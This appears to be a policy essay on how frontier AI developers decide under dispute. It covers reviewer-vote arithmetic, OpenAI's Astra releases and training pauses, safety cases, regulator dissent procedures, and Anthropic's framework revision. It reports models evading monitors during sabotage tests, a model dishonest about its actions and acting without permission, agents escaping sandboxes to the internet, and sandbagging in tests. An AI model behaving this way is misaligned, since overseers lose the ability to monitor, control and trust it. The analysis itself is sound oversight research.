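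If each reviewer independently approves 90% of safe changes and 30% of dangerous ones, requiring all three to approve gives a 27.1% chance of rejecting a safe change (1 − 0.9³) and a 2.7% chance of passing a dangerous one (0.3³).

| Rule | Safe change rejected | Dangerous change accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 30% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 21.6% |
| Two offices must both approve | 1 − 0.9² = 19% | 0.3² = 9% |
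| All three must approve | 27.1% | 2.7% |
| Any one approval is enough | 0.1³ = 0.1% | 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7% |

A company that consults one reviewer after another until one approves the change is following the last rule, though companies are unlikely to write that rule into their frameworks.

Reviewers who decide by majority vote accept fewer dangerous changes and reject fewer safe ones than a single reviewer does. If they must be unanimous, they accept far fewer dangerous changes than a majority would but reject far more safe ones, so the choice between the two rules depends on how common dangerous proposals are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

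If 200 of 1,000 proposals are dangerous, majority rule rejects 22 safe proposals and accepts 43 dangerous ones, while requiring unanimous approval rejects 217 safe proposals and accepts 5 dangerous ones. Unanimity prevents about 38 dangerous approvals but adds about 194 mistaken refusals, or about five for each dangerous approval prevented. It is the better rule if a dangerous approval is more than about five times as bad as a mistaken refusal. If only 20 of the 1,000 proposals are dangerous, a dangerous approval has to be more than about 63 times as bad.

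Someone who thinks a dangerous approval is 19 times as bad would prefer to require unanimity in the first situation and a majority in the second. That is a reason to reserve vetoes for the few proposals most likely to be dangerous, such as releasing a model near a threshold.

### Shared evidence

Reviewers rarely err independently, because they often read the same report about the same tests. If a model recognises a test and behaves well because of it, everyone who relies on that test makes the same mistake. Suppose three reviewers rely on the same evidence and reach the same verdict on half of all proposals, and judge the other half independently. Each error rate is then halfway between the rate for one reviewer and the rate for three independent reviewers.

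| Rule | Safe change rejected, independent | Safe change rejected, half shared | Dangerous change accepted, independent | Dangerous change accepted, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 3% | 6% | 22% | 26% |
| All three must approve | 27% | 19% | 3% | 16% |

Unanimity now lets through six times as many dangerous changes as it did when the reviewers were assumed to be independent. If the reviewers always relied on the same evidence, every rule would have the same 10% and 30% error rates as a single reviewer.

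Adding reviewers does not solve the problem. If half of the verdicts are shared, 20 reviewers who can each veto a change would still accept a dangerous one 15% of the time and reject a safe one 49% of the time. A company gains more from a second reviewer who runs different tests than from ten who read the same report.

The arithmetic also assumes that the rule does not affect how carefully reviewers check. A reviewer who knows that two others can stop a release may check less thoroughly, while one with the only veto may check more thoroughly or hesitate to use it.

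### Treating a threshold as crossed

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stricter of the two sets of protections it then used. The threshold for requiring these protections concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had reached it, but applied the protections because it could no longer rule this out as clearly as it had for earlier models. It called the step precautionary and provisional.

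Anthropic could take this step at launch partly because it had prepared for it. In October 2024 it had published plans for four layers of protection against misuse at this level: limits on access, classifiers that screen conversations live, slower monitoring afterwards, and a search for new jailbreaks. A company can apply a precautionary default quickly only if it has already built the stricter protections.

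By the time Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had trouble ruling out that its models had reached its threshold for automated AI research. It promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's abilities. Judging whether one model is clearly better than another is much easier than judging whether either could replace a researcher, so people who disagreed about the threshold could still agree that a report was due. The promise required only a report and did not restrict a model's release.

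OpenAI's tests leave a similar zone of uncertainty. Some of them can rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has. OpenAI says it has treated models in this zone as having reached the threshold "even in the absence of direct evidence". According to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, the company was assuming in December 2025 that new models could pose a High risk and was setting up an advisory Frontier Risk Council that would include experienced cyber defenders.

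OpenAI's 2025 framework includes a precautionary rule about sandbagging, which is when a model performs differently in tests than it would in real use, for instance by deliberately doing badly. Testers must either find a method that overcomes this or assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do.

In most other cases, OpenAI chooses when to be cautious. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it was cautious about the model's cybersecurity ability but not its autonomy. Outsiders can't rely much on a default that the company can apply to one uncertain question and not to another.

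The phrase "cannot rule out" also needs a limit, because a determined sceptic can never completely rule out a dangerous ability. A company that waited for certainty would apply its strictest protections to every model, which would block some questions from students and doctors. The company could instead set a probability in advance. For example, the stricter protections could apply unless the reviewers put the chance that the model has crossed the threshold below 5%.

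### Astra between August and September 2026

The most public test of a precautionary default was GPT-6 Astra. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in the model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests.

The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards for that level. OpenAI did not halt everything. It reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that some Astra training and tests already met the new requirements, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused. This is consistent with the framework if the new controls were the safeguards it required, but outsiders could not check because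 the framework had no detailed Critical standard to compare them with.

By 1 September OpenAI had stronger evidence, which showed that the precaution was justified in this case. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

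OpenAI's release of Astra two days later was a limited approval. The company restricted the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

The evidence on safeguards was mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. In a test modelled on the attack on Hugging Face, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time when its normal safeguards were off, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to sabotage certain tasks, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors.

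This matters because OpenAI relied on monitoring as one of its protections for the release. OpenAI answered that Astra misbehaved less than Sol overall and had evaded monitors mainly when testers told it to. A reviewer could accept this argument for Astra but reject it for a later model, because monitoring is most valuable when a model's alignment turns out to be worse than expected.

The conditions also inconvenienced ordinary users. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the safeguards could flag legitimate work as misuse, even work unrelated to cybersecurity. A person using ChatGPT might have to review the flagged action, while a task running through OpenAI's API would stop. OpenAI decides who counts as a trusted defender, so a security researcher outside the first group depends on the company's judgement.

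### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than a month later, OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

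OpenAI's researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing, and the company acted on them. That is encouraging, but we can learn little from it about how OpenAI settles a split, because there is no sign that anyone senior wanted to release the model anyway. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Safety and commercial interests therefore favoured the same decision. OpenAI also lost less than "cancelled" suggests, because it hoped to train the same base model further and use it in later versions.

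OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it was harder to monitor than Sol, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra. Both decisions may have been right, but the 2025 framework sets no limit on how far a model may fall behind its predecessor in monitorability or honesty. When a future model gets worse on one measure and better on others, reviewers will be able to cite both decisions as precedents but will have no rule to apply.

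### Pausing training and starting again

Holding back a finished model is simpler than stopping training, because the risk from training comes from a model that is still changing. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, until it had used smaller runs and tests to study how the models behaved, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted that run on 28 August but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

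OpenAI delayed the run until it had the evidence it had named, though it described that evidence only in broad terms. It did not say publicly what result would have kept the run on hold, and it decided for itself when the evidence was enough.

OpenAI was more exact about individual alerts. If its monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, so an unresolved disagreement should lead to a pause.

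OpenAI stopped training again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. To test its defences, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their closed environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

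OpenAI reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors, which is a weaker claim than having found no route at all. Someone who wanted to resume could call that standard reasonable, since no test can prove that a system has no flaws left. But the agents had just found several new flaws, which others could cite as a reason to wait.

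No outsider appears to have had a say in OpenAI's decision to resume frontier AI training, which it announced on 23 October, three weeks after the restart. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in their summer pilot, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

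In November, OpenAI went beyond repairs and said the responsible approach was to train frontier models without live internet access. An auditor can check a standing restriction like this more easily than a judgement that the defences are good enough.

### Safety cases and a veto for each senior reviewer

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases in frontier training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they cover only reinforcement learning, not the release of a model. A safety case should explain how the company trains the model to behave and how it contains and monitors it.

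The guidelines also set out how to handle disagreement, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the case, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, the company should be ready to pause every affected run.

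This is the unanimity rule applied to three people, but they are far from independent. They read the same safety case and work for the same company. The senior research leaders in charge of a run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on the Chinese news site IT之家. The company hopes this will make them push for safety, but it could also make a research head reluctant to veto a run that their own department has promised to deliver.

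The dissent report may therefore do more than the third veto, since its author has to look for evidence that the safety case leaves out. The author can't stop the run, but a leader who approves it over a written objection will find it harder to claim later that nobody knew. OpenAI described the guidelines as recommendations it was putting into practice and expected to revise. By mid-November it had introduced safety cases but had not published one showing how a dissent report fared.

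*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context, which makes it useful as a condition for resuming. An argument that a run is safe without internet access does not show that the same run is safe with access, so changing the conditions reopens the question even if nobody has changed their mind about the model.

### Proposals for shared thresholds

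OpenAI decided on its own pauses without knowing whether its rivals would hold themselves to similar standards, and it complained that pausing had put it at a competitive disadvantage. On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported a proposal from Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to set industry-wide thresholds. Before a model passed each threshold, the company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate. For the first threshold, the proof would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

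Altman and Brockman want to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that companies' perplexity figures are hard to compare and that the measure doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own figures, but they come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

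The proposal also doesn't say who would enforce the thresholds. Companies would keep the discretion they have now if they judged their own proof, while an outside judge would have something close to a veto. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body for early 2027, but a body that its members control might struggle to refuse one of them.

Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic said the delay had nothing to do with any safety incident. Outsiders can easily verify a pause measured in weeks, but they would also need to know what Anthropic wanted to have in place by the end of it.

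### One accountable decider or an independent veto

Supporters of a single decider argue that it makes responsibility clear. When one person accepts the residual risk, the board, a court and the public know whom to ask about it, whereas after a majority vote each member can point to the others. One person can also stop work quickly, as OpenAI did with parts of Astra's development within a day of its finding. A single decider sees the harm from either choice, while someone who holds only a veto may see little of the harm from refusing, such as security flaws that go unfound because defenders don't have the model.

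The counterargument is that accountability helps only if the consequences arrive in time. A release brings in revenue immediately, while the harm may come months later. Advice also does not reduce the decider's error rate if the decider can ignore it, and at OpenAI the decider appoints the advisers.

The strongest argument for an independent veto is that, even before anyone uses it, a company that knows an outsider can refuse a change has to start early on evidence that would convince the outsider. Adding a second, truly independent office also cuts the share of dangerous changes that get through, from 30% to 9% on the illustrative figures.

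That improvement requires the second office to be truly independent, and opponents of the veto have good reason to doubt that it would be. The company may choose the veto holder, pay them and supply most of their evidence, and few people are qualified for the role. A refusal also prevents less harm when a rival can release a similar model the next week. Adding the second office would raise the share of safe changes rejected from 10% to 19%, and some of those changes would have improved safety.

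Most of these objections are about badly designed vetoes. A company could limit the veto to decisions it can't undo and require the holder to name the evidence that would lift it. To avoid an indefinite delay, the veto could lapse after a fixed period unless the holder renewed it with reasons. This kind of veto would still block some safe changes, but each refusal would come with a list of tests to run.

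OpenAI already has something similar in the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release but does not have to name the evidence it wants. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee had any part in holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

Whether the company can undo a decision is, in my view of the published cases, the best guide to which arrangement fits.

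## How drug, nuclear and space agencies treat dissenting experts

Frontier developers have too short a record to show how an independent reviewer or a formal right to dissent affects decisions. Drug, nuclear and space agencies have had such arrangements for much longer, and researchers and auditors have measured some of the results.

### Advisory votes at the US Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new drug. Before deciding, it can consult an advisory committee, a panel of outside medical and scientific experts and patient, community and industry representatives. The committee normally meets in public to discuss the trial results and vote. The FDA chooses when to convene a committee and what to ask it, and does not have to follow its advice.

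*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), by researchers at New York University and Yale, compared 376 advisory committee votes from 2008 to 2015 with the FDA's later actions. The FDA went against its advisers 22% of the time. It was stricter than they were in 75% of those cases and more lenient in the rest, according to RAPS's *When FDA and advisory committees disagree*.

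A later study, *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023), seems to contradict this. It found that the FDA followed 262 of 298 votes (88%) from 2010 to 2021. For new drugs, 20 of the 25 disagreements were approvals that the advisers had opposed, so here the FDA looks more lenient than its advisers. But the earlier study counted only what the FDA did within a year of the vote, while the later one also measured the longer run.

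| Votes on new drugs, 2010–2021 | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers in favour, FDA had not approved | 22 of 149 | 5 of 147 |
| Advisers against, FDA had approved | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |

(The totals for 2022 leave out eight votes that the committees later replaced with a second vote on the same drug.)

After one year, the FDA had been stricter than its advisers in 22 of the 30 disagreements (73%), close to the earlier study's 75%. It then continued to approve drugs that advisers had supported as well as drugs they had opposed. Among the approved drugs, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. A third of the drugs that advisers opposed were approved after a delay.

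The delay may have been useful, because companies could run new trials in the meantime. However, the FDA usually approved these drugs without asking the committee to review the new evidence. It did ask its advisers again about six drugs they had opposed, and they changed their minds about all six. The FDA may have chosen cases in which the evidence had clearly improved.

The FDA and its advisers agreed 88% of the time, but the advisers did not necessarily persuade the agency. Daval and colleagues point out that advisers may predict what the agency was going to do, or that the agency may set up a meeting to favour the decision it wants. The number of meetings also fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. An agency that consulted its advisers only when it expected them to agree would have a high agreement rate. An AI developer could produce a similar record in the same way, so a count of the recommendations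 it accepted means little without a list of the decisions it never sent for review.

### The approval of aducanumab

In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug sold as Aduhelm, after an FDA advisory committee voted almost unanimously against the drug. The committee had considered whether it slowed patients' mental decline. The FDA approved it because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and had not asked the committee whether that was enough to justify approval.

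Three FDA advisers resigned. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* attributes such uproar partly to how rare these disagreements are. One of the three, Aaron Kesselheim, also co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues, who warn that overruling advisers without adequate justification can harm the agency's reputation. His experience does not affect their counts, but it may have influenced their interpretation.

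The drug failed commercially. In 2022 Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, restricted coverage mainly to patients in clinical trials, and in January 2024 the manufacturer, Biogen, announced that it would discontinue the drug. The advisers could not stop the approval, but doctors and insurers knew from the public vote that most advisers found the evidence weak. Insurers might have reached the same view without the vote, since they could read the trial results.

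By contrast, the public learned only from a newspaper that OpenAI's own advisers had opposed its adult mode.

### Two routes for dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear reactors, has formal procedures for disagreement among its staff. Under the non-concurrence process, an employee can object to a document while it is a draft. In one paper on reactor inspections, for example, NRC staff told the commissioners that they had considered such an objection about how inspectors screen out minor findings.

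Once the agency has adopted a position, employees and contractors can challenge it through the Differing Professional Opinion programme. NRC (2023) sets out these steps:

1. The employee normally tries to settle the matter with managers first. If that fails, the employee submits a written objection, which describes the position in dispute and what could happen if the agency keeps it. The employee can also suggest people to review the objection.
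2. The programme's manager screens the objection and may bring the employee and the decision-maker together to look for a quick settlement.
3. A panel, normally of three people, reviews the objection. One member comes from the employee's list, if there is one. Panel members may not have authority over the employee and, as far as possible, did not help to form the disputed position.
4. The panel agrees a written summary of the issues with the employee, investigates, and reports to the head of the responsible office or region.
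5. That person does not have to follow the panel but must give the employee a decision and the reasons for it.
6. An employee who is still dissatisfied can appeal to the NRC's most senior manager or, in some cases, to the commissioners. Contractors cannot appeal.

Having the employee agree to the summary makes it harder for the agency to answer an easier question than the one the employee asked. When the case closes, the employee can ask for the file to be made public, and managers decide whether to release it and what to redact.

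Panels sometimes side with the dissenter. In 2017, NRC inspectors recorded five violations at the Cooper nuclear plant in Nebraska, and a staff member objected that the agency had no grounds for them. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice*, a three-person panel agreed with the objection. A different panel upheld a complaint that the NRC had wrongly dismissed safety concerns at a plant in Washington state. The dissenter in the Cooper case thought the agency was too strict, and an AI company's procedure should likewise be open to a researcher who thinks a safeguard is too strict, such as the filter in the invented case.

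### What NRC staff think of the procedures

NRC employees use the two procedures about ten times a year or less, although the agency makes thousands of decisions, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). The low number could mean that informal discussion settles nearly all disagreements, or that staff are afraid to file.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*, an audit from 2000, notes that assessments in 1987, 1989 and 1994 all found that staff feared reprisals. In 2012 the Office found that the agency was doing significantly worse than in 2009 on negative reactions to people who disagreed with their superiors. Its *2015 NRC Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2016) listed the procedures for differing views among the three areas that most needed improvement.

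People who had filed objections reported the worst treatment. According to Utility Dive, a leaked NRC study found that everyone who answered a 2016 survey felt excluded from work activities and passed over for advancement. But the NRC had invited so few people that it redacted the numbers from the official copy to protect their identities, so "everyone" may mean a handful. People with a grievance may also have been more likely to reply, and their feeling excluded or passed over does not prove retaliation.

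*Chillin' at the NRC*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that 18% of NRC staff thought raising a concern would hurt their careers. It compares this with Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor that the NRC kept shut until 2004 because of its poor safety culture, where 21% of workers thought management tolerated retaliation. The questions were different, and the group is a critic of the NRC, but the comparison is uncomfortable for an agency that judges whether staff at other organisations can raise concerns without fear. It also suggests that OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises not to retaliate will not be enough to make staff feel safe.

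### The faster procedure of 2026

In March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cut the time it allows for handling staff dissent. It now aims to process non-concurrences in 11 to 15 business days, down from 59, and differing professional opinions in 11 to 21, down from a target of 135. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, argued that many of the issues were "not all that safety significant" and that nobody should spend years on them. Staff assigned to a case will also work only on that case until they finish it, which should save time without reducing scrutiny.

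King said the change would not make reviews less thorough, but the evidence for this is thin so far. The agency had tried the new procedure on two cases, both non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 business days. Under the 2023 rules for differing professional opinions, the panel had 75 business days just to write its report.

The NRC will use a new screening tool to rank each case's safety significance and decide how much effort it deserves. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) had recommended scaling effort this way, which is a sensible use of experts' time. But dissenters often believe an issue is more dangerous than their managers think. If the first ranking reflects the managers' view, the dissenter may lose before anyone has investigated the issue.

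The change is also part of a wider push for speed. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, quotes the commissioners' expectation that the agency's resources will move "from oversight to licensing".

### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart in February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when normally someone has to prove it is safe. OpenAI's rule for security alerts instead puts the burden on proving safety.

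NASA (2013) traces two of its later reforms to the board's report: technical authority and the protection of dissenting opinions.

NASA's technical authority system separates the people who judge safety from those who run projects. Project managers answer for cost and schedule. Engineering, safety, and health and medical staff have their own chains of authority, which also lead up to the agency's head, the Administrator. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes this as a check and balance. If a project manager wants to launch and the engineering authority objects, the dispute goes to the next level up in both chains, so the project manager's boss cannot settle it alone.

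This separation is stronger than the one between OpenAI's leadership and its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), but it ends at the Administrator, who heads both chains, much as a chief executive does.

The procedure for taking a dispute up these levels has been called Formal Dissent since 2020. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone judges not to be in NASA's best interests and that is important enough for higher management to review. Unlike Anthropic's reporting channel, it does not require a breach of the rules. According to the National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018), NASA interprets its best interests broadly, to include safety.

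NASA's dissent process requires a sound reason, and the dissenter has to ask specifically for the dissent to go through it. A mere preference does not qualify. *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an older NASA guide for staff, gives the example "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it."

NASA claims in its guide that dissents have often led to changes that improved safety, but it gives no success rate. NASA admits in *Dissenting Opinions* that before some accidents, people had technically sound objections that decision-makers never heard. *Stifling Dissent*, by POGO, a group that monitors the US government, compared dissent channels across agencies and found few public cases in which they had led to change. This may be partly because managers who quietly accept an objection have little reason to announce it.

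POGO distinguishes channels that only make sure leaders know about a dissent from those that investigate it and reach a conclusion. Agencies whose disputes are mainly technical tend to have channels that investigate. OpenAI's channel for safety concerns is closer to the kind that only informs leaders.

### Published disagreement at the European Medicines Agency

At the European Medicines Agency (EMA), dissenting experts sit on the committee that gives the agency's opinion on a drug. The European Commission then makes the formal decision. Each EU country appoints one committee member for a renewable three-year term, and the committee can add up to five specialists.

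The committee tries to reach consensus. If it fails, a proposal needs the support of more than half of all members entitled to vote, including any who are absent. With 27 national members and five specialists, that means 17 votes. If only 22 members took part and voted 16 to 6 in favour of a drug, the opinion would still be negative. The rule therefore favours caution, because an absence has the same effect as a vote against approval.

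The European Medicines Agency's *Committee for Medicinal Product for Human Use Rules of Procedure* (2024) requires members who disagree with the committee's opinion to give their reasons in writing. The opinion names them and includes their reasons as an appendix, and the agency makes the reasons public. A doctor can then see whether a close vote concerned a side effect that matters to a particular patient. The agency has extended its guidance on voting and divergent positions to all its committees.

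Dissents are published, but the rules do not require the majority to reply to them. The drug company can ask for a re-examination, with a different member leading the assessment, but a member who lost the vote cannot.

### How AI developers compare

| Procedure | Is the adviser or dissenter independent of the decider? | Does the public see the disagreement? | Must anyone answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
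| FDA advisory committee | Yes, but the FDA chooses when to ask and what | Yes, in a public vote | The vote does not bind the FDA |
| NRC differing professional opinion | No, but a separate panel reviews the objection | If the dissenter asks and managers agree | Yes, with reasons |
| NASA formal dissent | Partly, through separate chains of authority | NASA records it internally | Yes, higher management must decide |
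| EMA committee | Dissenters belong to the committee | Yes, with names and reasons | No |
| Anthropic's external review of a Risk Report | Yes, but Anthropic chooses the reviewer, with the trust's approval | Yes, without confidential material | No |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | No, leadership appoints it | No, but staff can request a summary | No |
| OpenAI's dissent report on a training run | Partly, the author is outside the training team | OpenAI had not published one by mid-November | Yes, the training team must |

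Anthropic's external reviews resemble the FDA's advisory committees, although the FDA's advisers speak before the decision and Anthropic's reviewers usually speak after it. OpenAI's dissent reports are closest to the NRC's procedure, but OpenAI's training team answers the objection, while the NRC requires an answer from the person who can change the decision.

The agencies' results may not apply to AI developers. The FDA, the NRC and the EMA judge other people's products and earn nothing from selling them. An FDA commissioner who ignores the advisers' public vote risks the agency's reputation. An AI developer's chief executive decides on the company's own model, and may lose revenue to a competitor within weeks by following unwelcome advice. NASA is a closer match because it builds and flies its own spacecraft, but it is a public body, and US law gives the public a right to request its records.

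Drug regulators also have settled test methods. A trial compares patients who take the drug with patients who don't, on a measure chosen beforehand, so experts who disagree about a result can still agree on what a good one would be. AI developers often lack that agreement, so the members of a committee voting on Anthropic's threshold for automated research might be answering different questions. The FDA had this problem too with aducanumab, when it relied on a measure that its advisers had not voted on.

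AI developers can also have less time to resolve a dissent. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, so a dissent that took 135 business days, the NRC's old target, could still be unresolved after the model it concerned had been replaced. The NRC's new targets would fit this schedule better, if they prove compatible with careful review.

The EMA's practice of publishing dissent does not require settled tests. A developer could adopt it by printing the SAG's minority views in a system card, without details that would help an attacker. Naming the dissenters would be harder to copy because an AI developer can dismiss its own researchers, whereas a drug company cannot dismiss the EMA's members, whom national governments appoint.

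## How Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote their frameworks amid dispute

Unlike a drug regulator, which cannot change the law on its own, a frontier developer can rewrite its own framework even while people are still arguing about whether it kept to the old one. Anthropic did this on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced version 2.2.

### What Anthropic had promised

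In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". This commitment limited absolute risk, which is the risk that remains from a company's own models regardless of what its competitors release.

The policy also required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below each threshold. If the company couldn't show this, it would "act as though" the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic followed this precautionary default when it released Claude Opus 4.

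If the required safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would use stopgaps that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. Failing that, it would withdraw the model from customers or, if the model wasn't secure enough against theft, delete the weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps only rarely.

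A footnote in the second version allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a rival had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest heavily in persuading the US government to act. This exception was wider than the one in the 2023 policy, which, according to GovAI, applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe.

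### What version 3.0 changed

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models | Must stay below acceptable levels | Anthropic assesses it, publishes the assessment and explains whether the benefits justify it |
| Doubt about whether a model can automate research | Anthropic treats the threshold as crossed | The threshold applies once Anthropic determines that a model has reached it |
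| Safeguards not ready in time | Stopgaps, then withdrawal, deletion of weights or a pause in training | A promised delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained the risk |
| Protecting weights from hostile states | Required at the higher threshold for automated research | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Notice to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Before Anthropic goes ahead with a model above a threshold | After executives approve the Risk Report, unless marginal risk plays a major role |

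Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards in place. It promised to keep the protections against biological and chemical misuse that it had introduced for Opus 4, and to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost was comparable. It also began publishing Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public safety goals.

The change in how Anthropic handles inconclusive tests may matter as much as the loss of the pause commitment. Under version 2.2, an inconclusive test led to stronger protections, but for automated research it now changes nothing unless Anthropic concludes that the model has crossed the threshold.

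The old policy also had a lower threshold for automated research. On 10 February, Anthropic published its judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach this threshold, a judgement it had found increasingly difficult to make. Two weeks later, it dropped the threshold and kept only the higher one. It also dropped the requirement to write a case showing that it had reduced the risks of misalignment to acceptable levels, although GovAI points out that Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis.

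Anthropic had a good reason to replace the threshold, because the survey of 16 employees had already shown how hard it was to measure. The timing still looks suspicious, because this was the threshold Anthropic was closest to failing.

### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back but no one wants to do so alone. Anthropic argued that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If it paused to build safeguards while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace, Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world might end up less safe. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

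In its announcement, Anthropic explained why its earlier plan had not worked. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence of danger would be clear enough to persuade other companies and governments to act. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing these tests was not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

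Anthropic also found that governments had acted slowly, and that some later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It gave the example of RAND's SL5 standard for protecting model weights, which the US research organisation itself calls "currently not possible".

That example does not quite fit the change, because Anthropic moved SL4, one level lower, into its industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic could still have doubted that it would reach SL4 in time. Its leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years, and the adviser who led the rewrite saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers by then without pausing development or slowing it to a similar degree.

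### Holden Karnofsky's defence

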